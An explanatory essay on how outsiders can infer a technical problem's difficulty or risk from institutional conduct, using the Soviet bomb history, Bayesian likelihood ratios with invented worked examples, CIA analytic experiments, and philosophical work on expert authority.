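# Inferring how hard a technical problem is from how institutions behave around it

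## What can be inferred, and from what

When people cannot check technical work themselves, they judge how hard or dangerous the problem is by watching the organizations that work on it. Intelligence officers do this with foreign weapons programs, investors with drug companies, and officials and journalists with companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They rely mostly on public evidence, such as what an organization publishes, who leaves it, which promises it keeps, and how fast it moves. In a well-known example from 1942, a Soviet physicist concluded from missing journal articles that other countries were working on an atomic bomb.

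### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940, Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) and Konstantin Petrzhak found that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. After Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet fission research nearly stopped, and Flyorov began training as an aircraft engineer. He kept checking American journals and found no new papers on nuclear physics. He took this as a sign of a secret project, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union resume its own research. If the West got a bomb first, he warned, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home. The translation comes from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

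He was right. Britain had decided in late summer 1941 to build a bomb, and in October Roosevelt had told his adviser Vannevar Bush to explore building one, as Holloway recounts in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The gap in the journals was also deliberate. In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, submitted for publication a batch of papers that physicists had "voluntarily withheld" during the war, in a letter that APS News (2024) reproduces.

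There is little evidence that Stalin promptly set up a bomb program in response to Flyorov's letter, as Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) claims. Retellings tend to give Flyorov all the credit for what followed, but nobody knows whether Stalin ever saw the letter. In *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the Soviet Atomic Project"), a history from Flyorov's own institute, Dyakov and Gurevich (2013) write that it is still unclear what happened to the originals of his letters.

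By October 1941 Moscow already had a report by the MAUD Committee, a group of British physicists who had concluded that twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy, had passed it to the Soviet embassy in London. Moscow did nothing with the report for months. The German army was closing on the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, found the material suspiciously good. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes a KGB officer as saying Beria feared that the enemy wanted to lure the country into enormous spending on work "which had no future."

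Flyorov's letters played some part in starting the Soviet bomb program. Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of science for the wartime State Defense Committee, later recalled that he went to the physicist Abram Ioffe because of a letter from Flyorov and material from military intelligence. The two men signed a short proposal, which led to the order Stalin signed on 28 September 1942. *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a documentary history from the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, prints the opening of that order, which required the Academy to resume work and to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. So Flyorov's inference was sound, and it was one of several grounds for a program that stayed small for years. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, wrote to Beria after the work of 1943 and 1944 that the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory", and Stalin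 ordered a crash program only after Hiroshima.

### What the gap in the journals could and could not show

In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy whether anyone could put nuclear energy to practical use. Vitaly Khlopin, who directed the Radium Institute and chaired the Academy's Uranium Commission, answered. Like Flyorov, he had noticed that foreign publications on the subject had almost ceased over the past year. He wrote that this alone gave grounds to think other countries considered the work important and were doing it in secret. But he judged a military use very unlikely during the war.

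The two men therefore agreed about what foreign physicists were doing but disagreed about whether it would produce results soon. The missing papers were evidence that capable people thought fission worth hiding, but they were little help in predicting whether the work would succeed soon. That depended on the physics, which capable people can get wrong. Khlopin's forecast was not foolish, since Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test of an atomic bomb.

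The dates also complicate the inference. Dyakov and Gurevich put the disappearance of open papers on uranium in the middle of 1940, more than a year before London or Washington decided anything. Physicists had started it on their own initiative. Spencer Weart relates in *Scientists with a secret* that in the spring of 1939 one group of them foresaw the power of nuclear weapons and tried to restrict what became known about chain reactions. Someone who drew Flyorov's conclusion in the summer of 1940, when the gap was just beginning, would have been premature, because Britain then had a committee of six physicists looking into the question. The fear that led physicists to withhold papers later helped to produce the bomb projects, so the inference was correct by 1942, but the gap had not begun as a side effect of a weapons program.

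An American who applied the same reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was building a bomb. In 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, two of the best Soviet theorists of chain reactions, submitted the second part of a review with a sound estimate of the critical mass, the amount of material that a bomb needs. It did not appear until 1983 because of the German invasion. Soviet physicists had moved to other war work, and there was no Soviet bomb project to hide. According to Linda Hall Library's account, Flyorov noticed that the Germans were silent too and concluded that they were building a bomb, but Germany essentially decided against one.

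### Insiders, outsiders and four kinds of conduct

An insider here is someone who can see the technical evidence directly, while an outsider sees only an organization's conduct and public statements. Flyorov was an outsider to the Western projects, but he knew enough physics to recognize which papers should have appeared. An outsider can become an insider, as Kurchatov did in the autumn of 1942 when he read the stolen MAUD report. He wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had supposed. He could learn this from the report because it contained the physics, whereas no number of missing articles could have shown it. Stolen information could still be unreliable, so when Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, Khariton's group checked all of it themselves.

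The atomic bomb made this kind of inference a regular part of intelligence work. Houghton (2013) argues in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, that the bomb made the abilities of a nation's scientists and the state of its laboratories a key consideration for intelligence for the first time.

Outsiders most often read four kinds of conduct:

- Disclosure is what an organization publishes and what it withholds, as with the fission papers.
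- Departures are resignations, along with the open dissent that often comes before them.
- Loosened commitments are rules that an organization set for itself and then weakened or dropped, such as a test it had promised to run before every release. AI companies publish rules of this type as safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do on finding them.
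- Racing is haste and heavy spending in order to beat a rival.

To interpret each of these signs, an outsider has to know the circumstances. Departures are one example. According to The New York Review of Books, Stalin and Beria had a list ready of the project's scientific leaders to arrest if the tests failed. A physicist who stays under that threat reveals very little about his confidence in the design. The same problem applies to racing. By 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, some 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. An outsider who knew this could infer how badly Stalin wanted a bomb, but would learn nothing new about whether a bomb was possible, since Hiroshima had already shown that it was.

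### Difficulty and risk

"Hard" and "dangerous" are easy to confuse. Technical difficulty is how much work, skill or luck it takes to make something function or to make it safe. Technical risk is the chance that the technology, as people actually build and use it, fails or does harm.

A modern airliner is very difficult to design, and thousands of engineers spend years on it, but it carries little risk for passengers. A gas heater without a flue is simple, and any competent fitter can make it safe by adding a flue, but in a closed bedroom it can kill a family with carbon monoxide.

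The missing fission papers were weak evidence about difficulty, suggesting that serious people thought a bomb might be within reach. Much of the conduct that worries people today is evidence about risk, or about both risk and difficulty in proportions that are hard to separate. Suppose a safety engineer resigns and says that a product is not safe. Perhaps nobody on the staff knows how to make it safe, or perhaps everybody knows how and the managers will not pay for it. The danger to a customer may be the same, but the first case calls for research and the second for an inspector. The resignation alone therefore doesn't prove that the problem is hard.

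### Conduct as a sign and conduct as a cause

An institution's conduct can be a sign of what insiders know about a technology's risks. It can also make the technology more or less dangerous.

Suppose a company plans six months of testing but stops after six weeks. The engineers may have seen such good results that more testing looked pointless, or the managers may expect bad results and not want them on file. The short test would be a sign of opposite things in these two cases, which can look identical from outside. It is much easier to infer the effect of the short test. Six weeks of testing will catch fewer faults than six months, so the product that goes on sale will be worse, whatever anyone at the company knew or believed.

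An outsider who treats conduct as a sign needs reason to think that insiders know something relevant and would have acted differently had they known the contrary. Treating it as a cause requires only an understanding of what the test was for. The difference matters most when there is a good incentive explanation, meaning one based on money, rivalry, law or politics that would hold whether or not the problem is hard. If the company stopped testing because a competitor had announced a launch date, outsiders learn almost nothing about what the engineers think of the product, but the undetected faults are still in it.

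The fission papers also mattered in both ways, as causes and as evidence. The physicists who withheld them worried, with reason, that a published result might help Germany. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a paper on calculating critical mass after wondering whether he should, and Holloway notes that Zeldovich and Khariton built their own calculation on it, which gave a figure of ten kilograms. Withholding a paper denied readers that kind of help, but Flyorov could still draw an inference from its absence.

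### Base rates and likelihood ratios

How much an outsider should infer from such a hole depends on two quantities. The base rate is how often something happens in comparable cases. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

An example with invented numbers shows how the base rate and the likelihood ratio work together. Suppose that 100 fields of research have some military use and 10 of them contain a secret weapons project, so the base rate is 10 percent. Publication stops in 9 of those 10 fields. In peacetime it also stops in 9 of the 90 fields with no project, because the money ran out or the subject went out of fashion. A halt in publication is then nine times as probable with a project (90 percent) as without one (10 percent), which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. Of the 18 fields that go quiet, 9 contain a project,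 so an outsider who notices that a field has gone quiet should raise the estimated probability of a project from 10 percent to 50 percent.

When a war starts, physicists leave for other work, censors hold back papers on all subjects, and publication stops in 45 of the 90 fields that have no hidden project. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.8. Now 54 fields are quiet, including the same 9 with a hidden project, so on seeing a field go quiet, the outsider should raise the probability that it has one from 10 percent to about 17 percent. The same silence is much weaker evidence than it was in peacetime because it has many more possible causes.

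Flyorov was reading in wartime, and the gap he found extended beyond fission. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. A general clampdown lowers the likelihood ratio of silence on any single subject. The ratio is lower still for anyone who shares Beria's suspicion of a decoy, since a government staging one would also have told its physicists to stop publishing.

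The base rate supported Flyorov's conclusion. Physicists in several countries had been working on fission along the same lines since 1939, with a war coming and a possible weapon in mind, so a secret project was far more probable there than in a field picked at random. Flyorov knew this because he was a fission physicist. Much of the strength of his conclusion came from technical knowledge he had before he opened a journal, and a reader without it would have had good reason to be less sure.

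An institution's conduct is evidence about how hard a technical problem is only if that conduct would be more likely in one case, hard or easy, than in the other. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the conduct if the problem is hard divided by its probability if the problem is easy, measures how strong the evidence is. If the ratio is one, the conduct is worthless as evidence, however dramatic it looks. Ratios far from one are rarer than commentary on resignations and broken promises would suggest. Few people who cite such conduct try to estimate the ratio, though the formula that combines it with a base rate is short.

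## How to work out what one piece of behavior is worth

The formula is easiest to use with odds. A 20 percent chance that a problem is hard means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each new observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 2, the odds rise to 0.5, which is a probability of 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 33 percent. This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem, which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried in the late 1960s as a way to warn of wars.

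### The procedure

An analyst can start by listing the rival hypotheses, including at least one that explains the behavior by incentives, and estimating how probable the behavior would be if each were true. To compare two hypotheses, the analyst divides the behavior's probability under the first by its probability under the second, then multiplies the prior odds of the first against the second by the result.

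Jack Zlotnick argues in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that supposing each hypothesis true in turn is easier on an analyst's pride. An analyst who has predicted a war will be tempted to defend the prediction. With this method, the analyst only has to estimate how likely the latest report would be if a war were coming and if one were not.

The incentive explanation usually falls under one of the other hypotheses. Zlotnick describes a big power that threatens a small neighbor and finally invades it. Before the invasion, reports arrive that troops are moving toward the border. The hypothesis "no invasion" covers both a big power that leaves its neighbor alone and one that bullies it without invading. After weeks of threats and military alerts, only the second is credible, and a bully would move troops too. The reports are therefore about as likely without an invasion as with one,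 so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds of invasion stay where they were. This reasoning is correct even though the invasion then happens.

A company working on a problem that is not hard might have a comfortable lead, or it might have a competitor about to launch. An outsider who knows about the competitor should estimate how a company facing that competitor would behave if the problem were not hard.

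People tend to neglect other possible causes of a behavior. *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (Fischhoff and Shaklee, 1977) reports experiments in which people learned that a second possible cause of an event was present, but did not change their estimate of how likely it was that the first had influenced it. They lowered that estimate only when they learned that the second cause had definitely had an influence. Outsiders are rarely that certain about a company's motives, so they will probably give too little weight to a competitor's launch date as another possible cause of what the company did.

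The procedure works less well for conduct that can change the outcome. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst who applied the theorem mechanically would reason that Kennedy was more likely to say this if missiles were coming, and would raise the odds of missiles. But Kennedy hoped that the warnings would prevent a shipment. In such cases, Zlotnick recommends asking directly what the odds would be after the warning if they had been even before it.

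Evidence also becomes less reliable as it gets older. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Governments reconsider their decisions, so even a sincere assurance becomes a poorer guide to current policy each month. A company's two-year-old statement about its product is less reliable for the same reason.

### The chain from the truth to visible conduct

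Estimating how likely a resignation would be if the problem is hard skips several steps. The problem's difficulty affects the evidence insiders collect, which affects what they believe and, in turn, what they decide. Outsiders then see part of what they decide.

Each of these links can fail. A company whose tests cannot detect a fault will get good results whether or not the fault exists. Insiders may disbelieve sound evidence, as Beria did when he suspected the British report on the bomb was a trick. They may believe it and do nothing, because acting costs too much or because the engineers who know are not the managers who decide. Or they may act where nobody outside can see.

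Outsiders can also reject a true account because it contradicts a wrong opinion they hold, even though the account could have corrected that opinion. Zlotnick observes that an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything as foolish as shipping missiles to Cuba would find it hard to believe refugees who said they had seen some.

One fact can be evidence for a second, and the second for a third, without the first being evidence for the third. Roche and Shogenji, in *Dwindling Confirmation*, show this with a pack of cards. Learning that a card is a heart doubles the chance that it is a red jack, from 1 in 26 to 1 in 13. Learning that a card is a red jack doubles the chance that it is a diamond. Yet no heart is a diamond. Similarly, an engineer's resignation can be evidence of bad test results, and bad test results generally suggest a hard problem, but if the engineer resigns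 because managers will not pay for a known repair, the resignation points to an easy one.

The chain is safe when the insiders' evidence screens off their behavior. This means that an outsider who knew the evidence, such as test results, would learn nothing more about the problem from the insiders' behavior. The formula that follows assumes this.

### Deriving the ratio

Suppose insiders get bad news, such as a failed test, with probability *a* if the problem is hard and *b* if it is not. After bad news, they take an action visible to outsiders with probability *p*. Without bad news, they take it with probability *q*. Bad news is more common when the problem is hard, so *a* is greater than *b*. Bad news also makes the action more likely, so *p* is greater than *q*.

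The probabilities *p* and *q* each combine whether insiders believe the news, whether they act on it, and whether outsiders can see them act. For example, *p* is about 0.5 if insiders believe bad news 90% of the time, act on that belief 70% of the time, and outsiders can see 80% of those actions.

If the problem is hard, the act can come about in two ways. Insiders may get bad news and act on it, which has probability *ap*, or get no bad news and act anyway, which has probability (1 − *a*)*q*. If the problem is not hard, the two probabilities are *bp* and (1 − *b*)*q*. Adding each pair and dividing the first sum by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

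[*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*] / [*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*]

Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, give a more general version for evidence in court. When a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene of the crime, jurors must judge whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there suggests guilt. The defendant's presence corresponds to the bad news and the testimony to the visible act.

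This example uses *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.2, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, with a prior probability of 20 percent that the problem is hard. These numbers, like all those in the worked examples below, are invented. Counts make them easier to follow, and how people lay out such information seems to affect their judgment. In an experiment with 43 intelligence analysts, brief instruction in laying it out made their probability judgments more coherent (Mandel, 2015, *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*). The table covers 1,000 imaginary problems, of which 200 are hard.

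| Problem | Insiders' news | Problems | Visible acts if *q* = 0.1 | Visible acts if *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Bad | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Hard | Not bad | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Not hard | Bad | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Not hard | Not bad | 640 | 64 | 256 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 228 | 432 |

With *q* at 0.1, insiders act in 84 of the 200 hard cases (42 percent) and in 144 of the 800 others (18 percent). The ratio is 0.42 divided by 0.18, or 2.33. Of the 228 acts, 84 concern hard problems, so an outsider who sees an act should raise the probability that the problem is hard from 20 percent to 37 percent.

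The act is much stronger evidence about the insiders' news than about the problem. Of the 228 acts, 160 followed bad news, so seeing one raises the probability of bad news from 32 percent to 70 percent. Roche and Shogenji prove that under screening off, as long as no link is a logical certainty, evidence supports the nearest link in a chain more than the next one, on any reasonable measure of support. How much support is lost at each link depends on the probabilities. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that a company's engineers have seen something alarming and still think that the problem is probably not hard.

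Suppose next that a competitor is about to launch, and that 40 percent of companies without bad news would now act anyway. Insiders then act in 96 of the 200 hard cases (48 percent) and 336 of the 800 others (42 percent). The ratio falls to 1.14, and the outsider's estimate that the problem is hard should rise only from 20 percent to 22 percent. The insiders know as much as before, but the act now has too many other causes, as a halt in publication does in wartime.

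Leaving *p* at 0.5 may be too pessimistic, because rivalry would also push some companies that did get bad news to act. If it gives every company that would otherwise have held back a one-in-three chance of acting, *q* still rises to 0.4, but *p* rises to 0.67, the ratio is 1.35 and the result is 25 percent. That is higher than 22 percent, but the event is still weak evidence, even if every newspaper reported it.

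### Two limits on the ratio

However the numbers change, the ratio can never exceed *a*/*b*, and it can never exceed *p*/*q*.

Cross-multiplying proves the first limit. The ratio is at most *a*/*b* if *b*[*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*] is at most *a*[*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*]. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives *q*(*a* − *b*), which cannot be negative because *a* is greater than *b*. The ratio equals *a*/*b* only when *q* is zero, meaning that nobody acts without bad news.

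The second limit is that the ratio cannot exceed *p*/*q*. The top and bottom of the fraction are both weighted averages of *p* and *q*, so the top is at most *p* and the bottom is at least *q*. The ratio reaches *p*/*q* only when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which means that the insiders' tests are perfect.

The first limit, *a*/*b*, is the worth of the insiders' own evidence. An outsider cannot learn more about the problem by watching the insiders than by reading their test results. If those results are little better than a coin toss, the outsider can learn little from a mass resignation over them. In the example, *a*/*b* is 4, so no behavior by the insiders could raise the outsider's estimate from 20 percent to more than 50 percent.

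The second limit, *p*/*q*, measures how closely the act depends on the news. It is 5 in the base example. With a competitor about to launch and *p* still at 0.5, it is only 1.25, so the act could not raise the outsider's estimate above 24 percent even if the tests were perfect. Outsiders can often estimate this limit without technical knowledge by finding out how often similar organizations do the same thing when nothing is wrong. If they do it nearly as often as when something is wrong, there is no need to estimate *a* and *b*.

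A small *q* matters more than a large *p*. A costly act is one that would be expensive for the organization if its real belief were different, which makes it harder to fake than a statement. For example, a company might withdraw its best-selling product one time in five after bad news (*p* = 0.2), but only one time in a hundred without it (*q* = 0.01). The ratio is then 3.4, and a withdrawal raises the outsider's estimate of the chance of bad news from 20 percent to 46 percent, even though most companies with bad news keep selling. Schum and Martin find the same effect in court, where testimony that goes against the witness's own preference deserves more weight than identical testimony from someone with no such preference.

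The overall ratio can be well below both limits. Schum and Martin point out that the value of testimony depends on how rare the reported event is, as well as on the ratio of its probabilities. Suppose that insiders get bad news in 4 percent of hard cases and 1 percent of the others, because their tests seldom find anything. Then *a*/*b* is still 4 and *p*/*q* is still 5, but the overall ratio drops from 2.33 to 1.12, since most of the acts come from insiders who had no bad news.

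The limits also depend on screening off, which means that each step depends only on the one before it. Schum and Martin find that a chain of inference with this property cannot be stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is. Otherwise, a witness's behavior can be evidence in its own right. Suppose that a company's safety tests are worthless, with *a* and *b* both at 0.5, so that the first limit is 1, but that hard problems also put projects behind schedule. Managers who are late drop a safety review 40 percent of the time even without bad news, compared with 10 percent for managers who are on time. If *p* is 0.5 for both, the ratio is 0.45 divided by 0.30, or 1.5. Outsiders learn something from the dropped review because it reflects the delay.

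### When the expected act does not happen

If an act raises the odds that a problem is hard, its absence must lower them. In the base example, insiders do nothing visible in 58 percent of hard cases and 82 percent of the others. The ratio for the absence is 0.58 divided by 0.82, or 0.71, so an outsider who sees no act should lower their estimate from 20 percent to 15 percent. With *q* at 0.4, the ratio is 0.90 and the estimate falls to 18 percent. In general, the ratio for an absence is one minus the numerator of the earlier fraction, divided by one minus its denominator.

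The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong as a general rule. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined it in 2009 using fossils. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms must once have lived. Finding a fossil of one supports common ancestry, so failing to find one counts against it. But fossils seldom form, and people dig in few places, so a search would probably fail even if the species were related. A failed search is therefore very weak evidence that they are not.

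Organizations can be just as hard to observe. If outsiders hear about only one act in ten, *p* falls to 0.05 and *q* to 0.01. Hearing about an act is worth as much as before, because dividing both numbers by ten leaves the ratio at 2.33. Hearing of no act is worth almost nothing, since the ratio is 0.98 and the outsider's estimate only falls from 20 percent to 19.6. Silence is strong evidence only if the act is nearly certain after bad news, perhaps because the law requires a report. With *p* at 0.95 and *q* at 0.1, the absence of a report would lower the outsider's estimate from 20 percent to 7 percent.

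Sober also discusses the astronomer Arthur Eddington's fishing net, whose mesh is so wide that it catches only large fish. The catch contains no small fish whether or not the lake does. Someone who follows a company only through its press releases is in the same position, since the releases will contain no failed tests whether or not any tests failed. So *p* equals *q*, and the silence has a ratio of exactly 1.

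Brewer recently objected, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, that the probabilistic account cannot make sense of the paleosciences, where researchers appeal to missing evidence that they had little hope of finding. Brewer argues that these appeals are justified because they give researchers a way to investigate related hypotheses. Likelihood ratios can handle such cases, since they give an unsurprising absence a small weight instead of none. But Brewer's account is good practical advice. An outsider who notices that nobody has resigned should check whether the staff could afford to leave and whether anyone would have reported it, because *p* depends on both. Similarly, the weight of a company's silence about its own results depends on the rules it publishes under.

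### The procedure in use

In August 1969 several American intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. Charles Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* reports that the CIA used the occasion to test the procedure. Six senior analysts from six offices gave starting probabilities of war that ranged from 20 to 85 percent. Each week in September they listed the events that had influenced them, and the lists were merged and duplicates removed. They then estimated how probable each event would have been if war was coming and if it was not. They could also list things that had not happened. Fisk's examples include a week in which the Soviet Union called up no reservists and a week in which propaganda against China did not increase. For comparison, the analysts also gave an intuitive estimate of the probability of war each week.

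No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability of war had stayed below the intuitive one all month. The sixth, who had started at 85 percent, had calculated figures above the intuitive ones throughout. This is weak support for the method, because it is a single case and any procedure that lowered estimates would have looked good in a month without a war. Zlotnick notes that the status quo usually continues in such tests, while the purpose of warning is to catch the few occasions when it does not.

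The written record was more useful than the forecasts. Before the experiment, the analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. From the record, anyone could see that one analyst had treated Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Fisk calls the method an accounting system for analysis and does not claim that it forecasts better. The CIA later applied it to the Middle East, and Schweitzer describes that work, with many reservations, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*.

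Listing the hypotheses is not enough to improve accuracy. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just trained in a standard method of weighing evidence against competing hypotheses with analysts who had not. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. Average error fell by 61 percent, however, when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then combined several analysts' estimates. An outsider working alone can adjust their own probabilities by hand. Combining estimates requires a few colleagues, ideally each writing down their own *p* and *q* before anyone compares answers.

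## When behavior adds to the technical arguments and when it does not

In the worked examples so far, the outsider could not see the insiders' test results. In practice, outsiders often have some of those results or a published argument about why the problem is hard. Someone who has read the argument still has to decide whether a resignation should change their mind.

### Argument and authority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, argued in 2007 that a good enough argument makes the standing of the person who gives it irrelevant. His essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on the site Read the Sequences, begins with two comparisons. In the first, Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener gives Barry's claim a 90 percent chance of being true and Charles's 10 percent.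 In the second, David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David explains his in detail, with references, while Ernie's explanation depends on several leaps of faith. The listener again gives the first claim 90 percent and the second 10 percent.

The listener then learns what was missing about each pair. Barry and Charles give equally good technical arguments, and their references check out, so Barry's lead over Charles almost disappears. David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, and David keeps his lead. A listener who knows only the speaker's authority still wants to hear the argument, and after learning the whole argument has little left to learn from the authority.

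Yudkowsky explains the difference with a diagram:

Truth → Goodness of the arguments → Expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favor, and experts who meet those arguments come to accept the claims. A listener who sees an expert believe something can reason backward along the arrows, first to the existence of good arguments and then to the truth. If the listener already knows the arguments, the expert's belief has nothing to add:

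P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

He compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90 percent of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 percent, whether or not they also know that it is night.

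Conduct comes at the end of this chain, so an outsider who has all the insiders' evidence, and can weigh it as well as they can, learns nothing more about the problem from what they do. Among the 1,000 imaginary problems in the previous section, insiders got bad news in 320 cases, and half of those problems were hard. Insiders acted visibly in 160 of the 320 cases and did nothing in the other 160, and half the problems in each group were hard. But an outsider who has seen an act can still learn from the news. After seeing the act, they should put the chance of a hard problem at 37 percent, and the news would move that figure to 50 percent if it was bad, or to 6 percent if it was not.

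One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had assumed what he set out to prove, and that by rearranging a few words one could argue just as well that authority screens off argument. This is a fair criticism of the two scenarios, which only describe what a sensible listener would think. Yudkowsky answered that the arrows in the diagram don't run the other way, because giving a theory's supporters more authority doesn't make the theory true or strengthen the arguments for it. The asymmetry therefore follows from the diagram, which is a claim about how experts form their beliefs and may be wrong in a given case.

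Philosophers have discussed a version of the commenter's reversal, in which a person's own judgment replaces the evidence behind it. Weatherson (2009) rejects it in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* using examples such as a man who knows he usually picks the wrong road. Nine experts tell him to go left, and after listening he also concludes that left is correct. If his judgment replaced the evidence, he would have to doubt that conclusion because his judgments are usually wrong, even though nine experts support it.

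The argument's larger weakness is that listeners seldom know all of an expert's reasons. Another commenter pointed out that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can do without authority entirely. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and some steps in an argument depend on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He would give a statement about probability slightly more credence if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if he had made it himself. But he also says that "algebra trumps authority," and that this let him find a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

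### What the arguments leave open

The most obvious gap is hidden data, because insiders may keep the technical facts secret, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) has done with codes, or publish only some of them. Insiders' behavior can then add information, though it adds little if the public evidence already explains it. Suppose a company runs two independent tests, each as informative as the insiders' news in the earlier example, and publishes only one, which went well. A reader should lower the chance that the problem is hard from 20 percent to 6 percent. The head of safety then resigns. If she was reacting to the published test, the estimate should stay at 6 percent, because the reader has already counted that test. If she was reacting to the unpublished one, her resignation keeps its full likelihood ratio of 2.33, and the estimate should rise to 13 percent.

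An argument may also be too specialized for the outsider to check. Yudkowsky assumes a listener who can follow the technical case, and says the case is only impressive noise to anyone else. Most outsiders can follow only part of it. The table below uses the same invented numbers for an outsider who reads the insiders' full report, concludes that it contains no bad news, and then sees the insiders act as if it did.

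| How often the outsider misreads such reports | Chance the problem is hard, after reading | After seeing the act as well |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6% | 6% |
| 1 time in 100 | 6% | 7% |
| 1 time in 10 | 8% | 15% |
| 1 time in 4 | 12% | 25% |
| 1 time in 2 | 20% | 37% |

Readers who misjudge technical reports half the time learn nothing about a problem's difficulty from reading them, so all their evidence comes from the institution's behavior. Very accurate readers can almost ignore that behavior. It is hard for readers to know how accurate they are, and the best way to find out is to judge old reports on problems whose answers are now known.

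Even a competent reader can have reason to doubt their own reasoning. Philosophers call such reasons higher-order evidence. In *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, Hedden and Dorst (2021) define this as evidence about what it is rational to think given one's evidence. Weatherson discusses an example from David Christensen in which someone solves a simple logic puzzle and then hears that she has taken a drug that impairs most people's logic. Christensen thinks she should become less sure of her answer, but Weatherson replies that her premises still prove it.

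If an outsider finds a report reassuring and then learns that fifty engineers were alarmed by it, their alarm suggests that the outsider missed something, even though it doesn't change what is in the report. It is usually better to look for the mistake, or pay someone else to look, than to settle on a view halfway between the two.

Finally, the experts may disagree. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* describes two people who have the same evidence and arguments about a question. If they reach opposite conclusions, at least one is wrong, and an outsider who can't tell which from the arguments has to look at the people instead.

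### Goldman's five sources

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out what an outsider can look at in such a case. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines a novice as someone who has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to judge between two experts. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have. Some of them are conduct and some are not:

- The arguments the experts give. Their content is technical evidence, but the way an expert argues is conduct. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, a novice who understands neither can take that as a sign of who knows more.
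- Agreement from other experts. This is conduct, since the novice sees only what those experts say or sign.
- Appraisals by other experts, including degrees and licenses. These are the conduct of the institutions that grant them.
- The experts' interests and biases. These are circumstances, and they help a novice decide how much an expert's conduct is worth.
- The experts' track records. These are past conduct that the novice can compare with what happened.

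Agreement is easy to overrate. If X already believes a hypothesis H, then learning that Y believes it too multiplies the odds by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Goldman points out that this ratio can be 1 even if Y doesn't always follow X. Y might go along with X only 80 percent of the time, but if that rate is the same whether H is true or false, Y's agreement adds no evidence about H for anyone who already knows what X thinks. So if ten employees sign a letter because a respected colleague signed it first, an outsider learns only that colleague's opinion.

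To show how interests can affect conclusions, Goldman cites a 1999 review by Friedberg and colleagues of studies of cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of better drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But if half the drugs in each group deserved a favorable conclusion (an invented figure), a company-sponsored study would be at most 1.1 times as likely to favor a drug that deserved it as one that did not. For a nonprofit-sponsored study, the limit would be about 4 times.

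Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. A novice who watches someone get many such questions right can conclude that the person knows something, without learning how they know it. Novices can eventually check a company's forecasts about its own products in the same way. Goldman admits that novices often can't get the records. Jurors, for example, can't look up how often an expert witness has been right.

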